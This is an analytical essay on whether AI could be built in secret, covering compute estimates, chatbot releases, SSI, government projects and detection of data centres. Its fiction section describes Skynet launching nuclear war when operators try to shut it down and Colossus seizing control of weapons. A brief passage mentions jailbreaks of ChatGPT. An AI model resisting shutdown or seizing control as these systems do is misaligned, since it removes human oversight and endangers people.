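Outsiders who estimate training compute have to guess how a company uses its chips, and their guesses have been poor. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used under 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates had typically been too high. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026) that many of the models used far less than 10²⁶.

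Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than more compute. He also said that AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) reports. Satellite images can't show which algorithms a company uses, so two companies with identical buildings may have very different models.

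Kaplan's article also gives an example of progress that an observer counting chips could easily miss. Developers first train a model to predict text, and they measure its errors with a number called the loss. The loss was about 0.904 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and 0.902 for its later o3, so the three were almost equally good at predicting text. But they scored 127, 142.5 and 149 respectively on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. IT之家 explains that reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards a model for good results, can greatly improve the model's abilities without changing the loss.

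The timing of training is also hard for outsiders to see. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had put off training its next model until January, and *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company could have seen either the original date or the new one. METR's researchers had access to confidential data and staff, but Anthropic removed from their published report the details of what was speeding up its work. McCandlish said the company removed them because they were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster.

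Kaplan's figures partly support the small-team argument. If some of the best models of 2026 needed under 10²⁶ operations, a group that already knew the right methods could have trained one in an ordinary-looking data centre. Discovering the methods there would be harder. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements have little effect or do harm in small training runs and help only in large ones. A team with a few hundred chips might try the right idea, see no benefit and drop it.

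### A different kind of AI

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches how AI might work like a brain, argues that a small hidden team could build advanced AI. He agrees that today's AI takes vast amounts of compute and labour, but he thinks this is because it is the wrong kind of AI, and companies are using scale and hard work to make up for a missing idea. He expects somebody to find a new kind that learns more like the brain.

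He guesses that an AI of this kind with human ability and speed would need about one gaming chip, even for training. The training would take a thousandth of the compute that developers were using for language models in 2022. He cites an Epoch AI estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-4, and a thousandth of that is 2 × 10²². In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, which are cheap by the field's standards and almost impossible to track. On the assumptions above, ten H100s would finish the training in about two months, draw 15 kilowatts and cost $28,000 to rent, which the Omegas could have paid from their savings.

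Byrnes differs most from other forecasters in how much labour he thinks is needed. Once the new kind of AI can do anything impressive, he expects it to take 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond people's in nearly every field. Ten researchers could do 30 person-years of work in three years. He contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI companies in which, by his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years. In Bostrom's terms, Byrnes expects fast progress because of low recalcitrance, rather than the enormous effort that explains it in *AI 2027*.

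His main evidence is again the brain. Its design has to fit in the genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes argues that today's language models get most of their power by imitating people, which makes them useful early but limits how far they can go. He thinks an AI that worked everything out for itself would be unimpressive for a long time, but once it could match people, it would need little more work to surpass them. His example is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled player, but little more to get it far beyond that.

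The researchers in this scenario might work openly. Byrnes thinks advanced AI would come from people who experiment with small models and publish their results, in a field that gets no more attention than any other academic niche. The public would overlook the project because it seemed unimportant, much as the Omegas' colleagues overlooked theirs, but here the researchers might not know what they had either. They would also have little reason to sell it. Training would be cheap, so they wouldn't need revenue, and an engineer could always spend the next week improving the model instead of preparing it for customers. Byrnes doubts that they would use it much even in-house before superintelligence arrived.

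The best reply to Byrnes is a long comment below the essay. The commenter argues that a new kind of AI will have weaker versions first, and that because these will be inefficient, they will be useful on big clusters long before they work on a gaming chip. More than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody with far more hardware would have a system that automated large parts of AI research. Developers would also combine the new method with language models and imitation to get results sooner, which would make the jump in capability less sudden.

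The commenter adds that a simple core doesn't guarantee a short project. About 30 pages could explain the core of today's language models, but developers needed many years to get from that core to the current models. The commenter estimates that even in Go, going from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much compute. Byrnes has asked his critics what bottleneck would hold the new AI back after it had become impressive, and poor efficiency is a plausible answer.

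The record since 2022 counts against the original basement story. In 2011 Yudkowsky expected a team like the AI start-ups of the day to build advanced AI with a few insights, but the first widely capable AI came from large organisations that spent heavily on hardware. The record is much weaker evidence about Byrnes's claim, which concerns a brain-like kind of AI that nobody has built and whose cost can't be inferred from the cost of training a transformer.

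Most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than five times the estimated compute of GPT-4 but were far more capable, so better methods can replace a lot of hardware. This makes another large reduction in compute more plausible, but no single new idea on record has come close to reducing it a thousandfold.

Byrnes also compared the missing idea to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was still open in 2025 despite a $1 million prize. He wrote that the solution might turn out to be simple and still take people a very long time to find. In November 2026 an Anthropic researcher proved the hypothesis using Claude, as The Business Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s letter is wacky* (2026) recounts. The sudden solution of a problem open since 1859 fits Byrnes's comparison. But one person solved it with a large company's AI, which conflicts with his expectation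 that language models would remain research aids in the same category as a search engine. If language models can find the missing idea too, the companies that own the best ones have a head start, though anyone who pays for a subscription can also use one to look for it.

No brain-like superintelligence had appeared by December 2026, but Byrnes had guessed that the new kind of AI was 5 to 25 years away, and he expects almost no warning before it arrives. If the commenter is right, it would leave more traces. It should first appear as an expensive and rather mediocre system on a large cluster, and satellite images, grid records and chip sales would at least reveal the data center.

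## Why the leading companies released their AI to the public

A company can't easily hide a large data centre, but it doesn't have to let anyone else use the AI inside. Since 2019, OpenAI has had to decide whether to let others use each of its models, and it published its reasons for several of its early decisions.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It had learned to do this by predicting the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was withholding the full model because people might use it maliciously. It released a much smaller version, with 124 million weights.

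This began what OpenAI called a staged release. After the small version, OpenAI released one with 355 million weights in May and one with 774 million in August. In the meantime, it worked with four research organisations to study the full model. Anyone could learn that the full GPT-2 existed and roughly what it could do, but only OpenAI and its partners could use it.

Other developers caught up quickly. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Researchers at Cornell University had found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from The New York Times, although a person had selected some of the samples. When OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, it acknowledged that larger models had come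 out since August. It kept to its plan anyway to give future developers an example of a complete staged release.

OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, which was much more capable. On 11 June 2020 it began offering access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get text back. OpenAI (2020) said it preferred this to a download because sales would help pay for research, most organisations would find such a large model too expensive to run themselves, and the company could cut off customers who misused it. At first it admitted only approved customers. It had received tens of thousands of applications by 22 September, when it announced that it was also licensing GPT-3 to Microsoft (OpenAI, 2020).

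OpenAI has sold its best models in this way ever since, so customers can use them without learning how the company made them.

ChatGPT was less new than it looked when OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. According to OpenAI, it was a version of GPT-3.5, which had finished training early that year. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four of its makers for MIT Technology Review. One of them, Jan Leike, who led the team responsible for making OpenAI's models do what users want, said the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. OpenAI co-founder John Schulman said ChatGPT didn't do much better than those models on standard tests, but was easier to use.

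OpenAI's staff didn't expect much from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) quotes a Forbes report that the company had shelved the chatbot in the autumn of 2022 to concentrate on tools for particular fields. It reversed course in November, after those tools had failed to catch on in-house and public interest in AI had surged around image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Willison (2023) quotes another press account, which describes a staff betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and the real number passed one million within five days. Many employees, including some who worked on safety, hadn't noticed the launch.

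Estimates of ChatGPT's later growth vary. MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023) gives 100 million users in January 2023, which would make it perhaps the fastest-growing internet service ever. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, puts more trust in a New York Times figure of over 30 million users after two months. The Times figure came from people who knew OpenAI's own data, while the 100 million figure came from a company that estimates web traffic partly from browser extensions.

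The Omegas work hard to keep people from noticing Prometheus. Most people didn't notice OpenAI's technology until they could type into a box on a website, even though the company had already been selling much the same thing. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that people who spend so much time working on these models forget how surprising they can be to everyone else. The public can therefore be unfamiliar with an AI that nobody is hiding, and its builders may not realise how much it will matter.

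### Rival chatbots and downloadable models

Google was the first to build a large language model from its transformer design. According to the Computer History Museum, others followed, but most of them kept their chatbots private while they worked on the flaws and risks. The release of ChatGPT led them to abandon this caution within months.

By early February 2023 Microsoft was building OpenAI's technology into its Bing search engine and Office software. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February and opened it to the public in March. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, partly because it didn't want to speed up the field. It launched Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day OpenAI launched GPT-4. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in China two days later.

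Some companies went further and let people download their models. Meta gave researchers the weights of its Llama model in February 2023, and in July it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to use, including most businesses. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025. That August, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2. By November 2026 Willison was writing about using a laptop to run a Qwen model with 27 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba.

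A company that gives away weights can't charge for each use or take the model back. OpenAI (2024) listed three benefits that might make up for this: a better-known brand, easier recruiting, and outside developers who build on the company's technology and improve it. Few customers will pay much for something they can download, so companies that sell access have to keep offering clearly better models. This is close to the competition that Tegmark thought would ruin the Omegas' business if progress were slow.

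### Money, staff and competitors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Altman said it became a commercial enterprise "to pay the bills," especially for computing (Fortune, 2024). The company had already given revenue as a reason when it announced its API in 2020.

Revenue is a poor explanation for the ChatGPT launch. The chatbot was free, and OpenAI paid for the computing behind every answer. The company added a paid subscription only in February 2023. At first, the launch benefited OpenAI more by attracting investment, including a $10 billion deal with Microsoft. Investors can understand the significance of tens of millions of users without knowing how the model works.

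By 2026 the leading companies could hardly have stopped selling their AI. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would come to about $68 billion over a year, and its commitments to buy compute equal 13 years of revenue at that rate. It can meet them only if sales keep growing quickly or investors believe they will. OpenAI had also set itself ambitious targets, including one billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. The Information (2026) reported on 28 July that ChatGPT was close to that number.

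A famous product also helps a company hire, because people want to work on something their friends have heard of. This seems a weaker pressure than money, because a company could let its researchers become well known by publishing papers, without selling anything.

OpenAI said it wanted feedback on ChatGPT, and the public gave it some that it couldn't have produced itself. Before the launch, everyone at OpenAI and outside groups had tried to make the chatbot misbehave, and trusted users had tested early versions. Even so, the public soon got it to write code for stealing credit card numbers and songs praising crimes. OpenAI added successful tricks of this kind, known as jailbreaks, to its training and testing material.

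But the team already knew about most of these failures. Leike said OpenAI had known before the launch that jailbreaking was possible, and Agarwal said GPT-3.5 also gave every kind of unwanted answer that the model gave before release. The public mainly showed them which flaws mattered most. Schulman, for example, had underestimated how much people would care about the chatbot's politics. A secret developer could find many of the same flaws with a few thousand paid testers, but would have more trouble guessing which would cause an uproar.

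Competition explains the timing best. According to Willison, the New York Times reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to keep other companies from upstaging it. This fits the Forbes account, in which the success of Stable Diffusion helped change the company's mind. A developer that is years ahead can wait until its product is finished, but OpenAI thought it might be only months ahead, and it launched a chatbot that few of its own staff found useful.

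The competition also changed what companies could safely release. People tolerated ChatGPT making things up because they saw it as a toy, Agarwal said, but a single false answer from Google or Microsoft became big news because they were offering search engines. Google had more to lose from an early launch than OpenAI did, which may be one reason it held back its chatbot longer.

### The argument for gradual release

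OpenAI also argued that releasing AI step by step, which it called "iterative deployment," was safer than keeping it in the laboratory. It made this case most fully in OpenAI (2024), a comment to an American government agency that was considering rules for open-weight models.

The argument for release is that testing can't reveal every way people will use or abuse a model, so developers have to learn some of it from real use. The public also needs time to get used to each new ability. Because algorithms improve and compute becomes easier to get, abilities that only a few companies have today will eventually spread widely, whatever those companies do. On this view, it is better for schools, employers and governments to encounter these abilities in small steps than all at once.

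OpenAI preferred to take these steps with models it ran itself. It reported that it had worked with Microsoft to detect and disrupt several state-backed groups using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to help with hacking. If those groups had downloaded the weights, they could have run the models on their own computers, and OpenAI would never have seen what they were doing. This is a good reason to prefer an API to a download, but it doesn't show that a public API is safer than no release, because the hackers wouldn't have had the models if OpenAI had kept them in-house.

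The company made an exception for dangerous models. Under its rules at the time, it would not release a model it rated a "High" or "Critical" risk in areas such as hacking or biological weapons unless safeguards reduced the risk to "Medium." It suggested first warning the operators of important infrastructure, or giving them early access, so that they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic did something similar with its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026. But if companies hold back their most dangerous models, the public won't see the advances it most needs to prepare for unless somebody describes them.

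Critics object that public releases speed up the race. When a product succeeds, competitors learn what is possible and investors learn that people will pay for it. Investors then put money into the field, companies spend it on chips and researchers, and the next models arrive sooner. Society still gets AI in small steps, but has less time to adjust to each one.

If it took ten years to get from the first popular chatbot to AI that surpasses people at everything, and the public saw a new model each year, it would get ten warnings, a year apart. If the releases attracted enough money to cut the ten years to four, the same ten warnings would arrive less than five months apart. A developer that worked in secret for the full ten years would give no warnings, but governments would have more than twice as long to prepare as in the four-year case, though for something they knew only in theory. Which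 approach is better depends on whether people prepare because they have time or because they have seen what AI can do.

There is good evidence that ChatGPT sped up the race. Heaven described a gold rush among companies and investors worldwide within three months, and Google, Anthropic and Baidu all released chatbots in little more than a week of March 2023. It is harder to say how much of this OpenAI could have prevented by waiting. Several companies already had the technology, and OpenAI's fear of being upstaged suggests it expected somebody else to go first. But Anthropic had a working model for months and didn't release it until after ChatGPT, so a rival launch that winter was not inevitable.

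### A company that didn't want to sell

Among real companies, Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) comes closest to developing advanced AI without customers. Ilya Sutskever founded it in June 2024, the month after he left his job as OpenAI's chief scientist. SSI announced that its only goal and only product would be a safe superintelligence, and that its business model would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

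JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* relays a 2025 Wall Street Journal report on secrecy at Safe Superintelligence (SSI). SSI said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence. It had about 20 employees and discouraged them from mentioning the company on their LinkedIn profiles. According to one source, job candidates had to put their phones in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, before entering the office. SSI's website contained little more than a 223-word mission statement.

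Even so, SSI is not secret in the way the Omega team is. Its founder and investors are publicly known, and its aim is in its name, but it hides its methods and progress. Sutskever told associates that he had found "a different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's, but he did not say publicly what it was.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion more in 2025 at a valuation more than six times higher. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that even the investors had seen little of its research. This is strong evidence that an AI company can raise money without having users.

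But few people could have raised the money. Sutskever was one of the three researchers behind AlexNet, the 2012 image recognition system that, as the Computer History Museum explains, started the dominance of today's methods. He then helped develop the technology behind ChatGPT. His reputation rested on work that others had published, sold or tested in public, and an unknown researcher with the same idea would have had much less to show.

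In November 2025 Sutskever sounded less sure of the plan. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, he said maybe. He still saw an advantage in staying out of day-to-day market competition. But he said SSI might change course because superintelligence might take a long time and because it would be valuable for the world to see powerful AI in action. He thought people would understand it much better by seeing it than by reading an essay about it. Even if SSI did go straight for superintelligence, he expected to release it gradually.

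This brings his position close to OpenAI's, although he had founded SSI to avoid OpenAI's way of working. He disagreed mainly about when the public should first see the AI.

SSI then needed more computers. On 27 July 2026 Nvidia announced it would invest in SSI and give it access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's new generation of computing equipment. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that this should increase SSI's capacity to train models tenfold. SSI had mainly used chips from Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, is also an investor. Sutskever said he had research that deserved to be scaled up. Nvidia said it agreed to the deal only after it got "rare access" to that research, so SSI had to share some of its secrets to get the chips.

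The deal is relevant to Byrnes's idea that a small team with the right insight could build superintelligence on a few chips. Sutskever also believes that progress now depends more on new ideas than on scale, and his company is tiny by industry standards, but two years after founding it he wanted a very large computer.

*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (Globes, 26 August 2026) puts Nvidia's investment at about $5 billion and SSI's total funding at $7 billion. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because SSI had already raised about $3 billion in two earlier rounds. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, $7 billion would pay for about fifty training runs of 10²⁶ operations, so a company can afford to train a frontier model without selling anything. But Anthropic was taking in $7 billion from customers every five or six weeks, and could spend it on many more experiments.

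By then SSI had more than 50 employees, and some of its investors were reportedly pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. One investor, Gavin Baker, said SSI would launch its first language model by early the following week. Globes also reported rumours that people close to Sutskever were already testing the model and that it could update its weights while reading a document. Most language models keep the same weights after training and retain nothing from a document once the conversation ends.

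The rumours are weak evidence about the model. Baker's remark is better evidence of a change of plan, because he had invested in the company, though Sutskever said nothing. The company had promised to release nothing before superintelligence, but according to Baker it was about to release a language model after a little over two years.

### Why the Omegas didn't need customers for their AI

The Omegas never face this pressure, because Prometheus pays for itself from its first evening. No real developer has started from that position. When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, the company's best-known model was GPT-2, whose main achievement was writing a few convincing paragraphs. GPT-2 could not have covered its own costs by doing small jobs online. OpenAI needed years of outside money to build a model that many people would pay for, and its investors knew what they were funding.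 SSI started later, with better methods and a famous founder, but it also had to raise billions before it had anything to sell.

This order of events makes a project like the Omegas' much less likely, but it is less of an obstacle for a company that already has a successful business. The company can use the income from its public models to train a better one and keep it for its own researchers. If the new model speeds up their work enough, the company may even earn more in the long run. In the meantime, it would have to keep customers and investors satisfied with the older models, and competition would limit how long it could withhold the new one.

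## Hidden government projects in fiction and in fact

Unlike Safe Superintelligence, a government can pay for a project out of taxes, so it needs no customers or investors, and it can imprison people for revealing it. In fiction, Colossus and Skynet both serve the American military, but neither stays hidden for long.

### Colossus, Skynet and the Machine

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the scientist Charles Forbin builds a supercomputer for the US government deep in the Rocky Mountains. Colossus has its own nuclear reactor and controls the nuclear weapons of the United States and its allies. The project is secret during construction, but the president announces it to the world early in the film, once Colossus is switched on. A deterrent only works if the enemy knows about it. The comedy *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) had already joked about this, with a Soviet doomsday machine that fails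 to deter an attack because the Soviets haven't announced it yet.

Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian. The CIA had seen signs of a large Soviet defence project but didn't know what it was. Both governments let the machines communicate, and the machines merge and enforce their orders with missiles. The governments then lie to the public. The Americans say that a test missile went off course, and the Soviets say that a meteorite hit a Siberian town. The public knows that Colossus exists, but not that its makers have lost control of it. The president openly boasts of having handed the weapons to a machine, so secrecy during construction does not cause the loss of control.

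Skynet's builder changes from film to film. In *The Terminator* (1984), Cyberdyne Systems builds it for the American nuclear forces. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Congress passes a bill to fund it. Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, becomes self-aware 25 days later, and starts a nuclear war when its frightened operators try to switch it off. Cyberdyne keeps secret that its technology came from the wreckage of a robot from the future. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the military develops Skynet and uses it against a computer virus, without knowing that Skynet is the virus. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), Skynet is an operating system for the public's devices.

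Secrecy does the most harm in the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016). After the September 11 attacks, the programmer Harold Finch builds the Machine, which searches the government's surveillance data for people planning terrorist attacks. The few officials who know about it carry out a bombing to protect the secret, killing Finch's business partner. In the third season, an anti-government group publishes documents about the programme. A senator denies that the Machine exists and orders it shut down. A private intelligence firm brings in a rival system, Samaritan, which lacks the limits Finch built into the Machine.

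| Story | Who pays | Who knows at first | When the public learns | What secrecy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Colossus* | The US government | Officials and the designers | At the launch, early in the film | Sets the scene, then hides the loss of control |
| *Terminator 2* | Congress, through a contractor | Officials, legislators and the company | The film doesn't say | Hides where the technology came from |
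| *Terminator 3* | The US military | Its own developers | When the missiles fall | Sets the scene, while Skynet hides its own spread |
| *Person of Interest* | The US government | A few officials and the builders | After a leak, which officials deny | Causes killings and leaves nobody to object |

The series was in its second year on air when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, gave journalists documents about real mass surveillance in June 2013. The agency had been publicly known for decades and was building an enormous data centre in public view in Utah, but it had hidden what it was doing with its computers.

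### The Manhattan Project

People who imagine a secret state AI project usually have the Manhattan Project in mind, the American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. It cost about $2 billion, more than $30 billion in today's money, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. *Restricted Data* (2021), Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy, describes how the government kept the project secret.

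The army divided the work so that most employees knew only their own task. Tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge in Tennessee without knowing that they were separating uranium for a bomb. The government also asked newspapers not to mention atomic research, but in March 1944 the Cleveland Press described a closed town in New Mexico run by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, along with rumours about what he was making.

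The Manhattan Project's leaders hid the money from most of Congress by taking it from broad wartime budgets. They briefed a handful of congressional leaders in 1944, when the sums had become too large to pass without their help. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had asked about the plant at Hanford, Washington, in 1943. The secretary of war asked him to leave it alone, and he did. Truman got a full account only in April 1945, after he became president.

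Soviet intelligence learned much more about the bomb project than Congress did. The physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall worked at Los Alamos, the closed town in New Mexico, and each passed on details of the plutonium bomb without knowing that the other was also a spy. When Truman told Joseph Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew about the project. The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was nearly a copy of the American one.

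In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He concluded from this secrecy that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin.

Wartime secrecy worked best on people who accepted it, such as senators and newspaper editors. A state AI project might likewise keep its plans from voters and most legislators for years, but that would be little evidence of whether a foreign government knew about them.

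The atomic bomb was easier to hide than AI in one respect, because nobody was selling it. Most of the people who know how to build the most capable AI systems work for companies with products on the market. Those companies also spend on a larger scale than the Manhattan Project did. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would spend more in a year than the entire Manhattan Project cost, even after adjusting for inflation.

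### What governments have done in the open

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, publicly proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence as its leading recommendation. The commission wanted the government to give long-term contracts and money to AI, cloud and data centre companies, which is closer to a large subsidy than to a secret government laboratory.

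Two months later President Donald Trump hosted the announcement of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the investment firm MGX to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Stargate is as large as a state project but privately funded. Trump's main contribution was a promise to help with electricity. OpenAI has since disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI converts to the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips.

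The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing to a national AI project that the United States has started. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. He put it under the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories that grew out of the Manhattan Project. By July 2026 it had picked 278 projects, according to EIN Presswire's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026).

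The Genesis Mission's budget is modest by the industry's standards. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion and that industry has committed $2.5 billion, partly as compute and access to models. Together these commitments are less than Anthropic spends on compute in a quarter. Both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee proposed capping funding for Genesis work at about $468 million instead. The mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that funding was limiting what it could do.

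FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* describes a gateway through which scientists choose an existing frontier model and start work without waiting for a purchase order. For this mission, the government is a customer of the same sort of AI companies that serve the public, and it does not depend on a secret model of its own.

However, some of the work is closed. According to *The Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026), the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, will focus on classified AI development, among other things. The Defense Department expected to put more than $1.3 billion into Genesis in the next fiscal year, up from over $200 million, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026). One of the mission's published challenges is to design weapons components faster with AI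 agents. Outsiders can learn that this work exists and roughly what it is for, but not how far it has progressed.

The armed forces buy commercial models too. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic had already announced a limited release of Claude versions for national security agencies that work with classified information.

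Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, was reportedly using Claude when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision. He also said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in a strike that hit a school in Minab. By 26 November, according to Newsweek, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

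In takeover stories, the builder usually knows what the AI is for and the public doesn't. With Maven, anyone could buy a version of the model the military used, and even the company that made it didn't know everything the military had done with it.

### What limits a project nobody has seen

None of this rules out a larger state project that is still secret. The claim that no hidden project leads the field is much easier to defend than the claim that none exists, because a leading project would need a great deal of equipment, and outsiders can estimate how much there is. A project a year behind the leaders could manage with far less.

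China is the country people most often suspect of running a secret AI project, but it is short of chips. American export controls restrict what it can buy, and Huawei, its main domestic supplier, can't get enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* cites an Epoch AI estimate that Huawei's chips in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia sells. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

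In November 2026, Epoch AI published an estimate for one of the largest AI data centres in China, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* explains that the researchers counted and measured the cooling equipment in satellite pictures, then used the amount of heat it could remove to infer how much electricity the computers could use. They estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for a delay between sale and installation. They checked their figure of 286 megawatts for four buildings against the capacity of the site's electrical substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

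Three of the four buildings at Huawei's Horinger data centre were running by August. Epoch AI infers this in *Huawei Horinger* partly from smears of colour on the cooling fans, which show that the blades were turning, and in one case from cars parked outside. It estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of power and computing power equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, find that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028.

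But 7% of the largest site is still a lot of compute. Under the assumptions used earlier, the equivalent of 81,000 H100s could carry out 10²⁶ operations in about 36 days. Most Claude models of 2026 needed fewer operations than that. If the Chinese government took over Horinger for five weeks, it would have enough compute to train a frontier model, provided it already knew the right methods.

Horinger is also a poor test of whether anyone could hide such a site. Huawei had announced the campus, so the researchers knew where to point the satellites, and the local government published a notice when one building was complete. A state that wanted to hide a data centre could put the computers underground or spread them over several ordinary-looking sites. It would still need to supply power and remove heat, but an analyst would have to notice this among thousands of other industrial buildings.

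Estimates of China's total compute leave more room for a hidden project. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two separate methods, counting chips and working back from what Chinese models need, and both gave the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. It describes the figure as accurate only to within a factor of ten, because nobody knows how many chips are smuggled in or how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington research group, puts the total at 4.6 million. The two estimates differ by 1.8 million, slightly more than all the compute that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI.

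*The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that published estimates of China's data centre capacity varied by a factor of 15. Some of that difference may come from dates and definitions, but it shows how much could escape notice. Several of the largest data centre landlords have never been listed on a stock exchange, so they don't file the kind of accounts that help analysts in the United States.

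Renting computing power would be even harder to see from space. According to ServerNews, Chinese users had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in foreign data centres in 2026, and the Institute for Progress expects 2.8 million by the end of 2027. A government could rent some of this through an ordinary company, but it would then depend on the foreign owner not to look too closely at how it was used, much as the Omegas depended on Amazon.

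A hidden project would also have to keep building to stay ahead. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest known AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a secret site that matched the largest known one when it opened, but never expanded, would have a quarter of the leading site's computing power 14 months later. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projected that the leading system in 2030 would need two million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of electricity, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors.

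The need for researchers limits a secret government project less than the need for chips does. The project would have to hire experienced researchers, and colleagues would notice if dozens of well-known ones resigned and disappeared, just as Flyorov noticed the missing papers. But leading AI companies already leave much of their research unpublished, so a researcher who stops publishing may only have changed jobs.

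By December 2026 there was good reason to doubt that any hidden state project led the field. For China, the shortage of chips is strong evidence, because Chinese developers still trailed American ones even with all the advantages of working in public. A hidden project could copy American models as those developers do, but copying would not by itself put it ahead. This reasoning would not apply to a very different kind of AI that needed far less computing power, such as the one Steven Byrnes expects.

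The case is weaker for the United States, which had about 75% of the computing power in the *Trends in AI Supercomputers* dataset. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute belongs to organisations other than the leading AI developers, which leaves many chips that nobody associates with a frontier model. The nuclear security agency's classified work shows that governments are already developing AI in secret, but outsiders can't tell whether any of it involves training a large general model.

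### Could a government still take over?

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) is the best-known argument that the American government will start an AI project. Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, predicted that it would have one in some form by 2027 or 2028. He thought that once officials believed superintelligence was close, they would find it absurd to leave it to a start-up. In his account, the leading companies more or less voluntarily join a national effort, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure location.

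One reason he gives is that companies can't protect their models from foreign spies as well as a military programme could. If AI begins to improve itself quickly, he thinks somebody will have to make dangerous decisions within weeks, and he would rather leave them to an established chain of command than to a company's board. He also wants the United States to stay ahead of China.

Aschenbrenner's project resembles Colossus more than the Omega team's project in *Life 3.0*. He expects Congress to vote enormous sums for chips and power, so the public would know that the project existed but would no longer know what the researchers were building or how well it worked.

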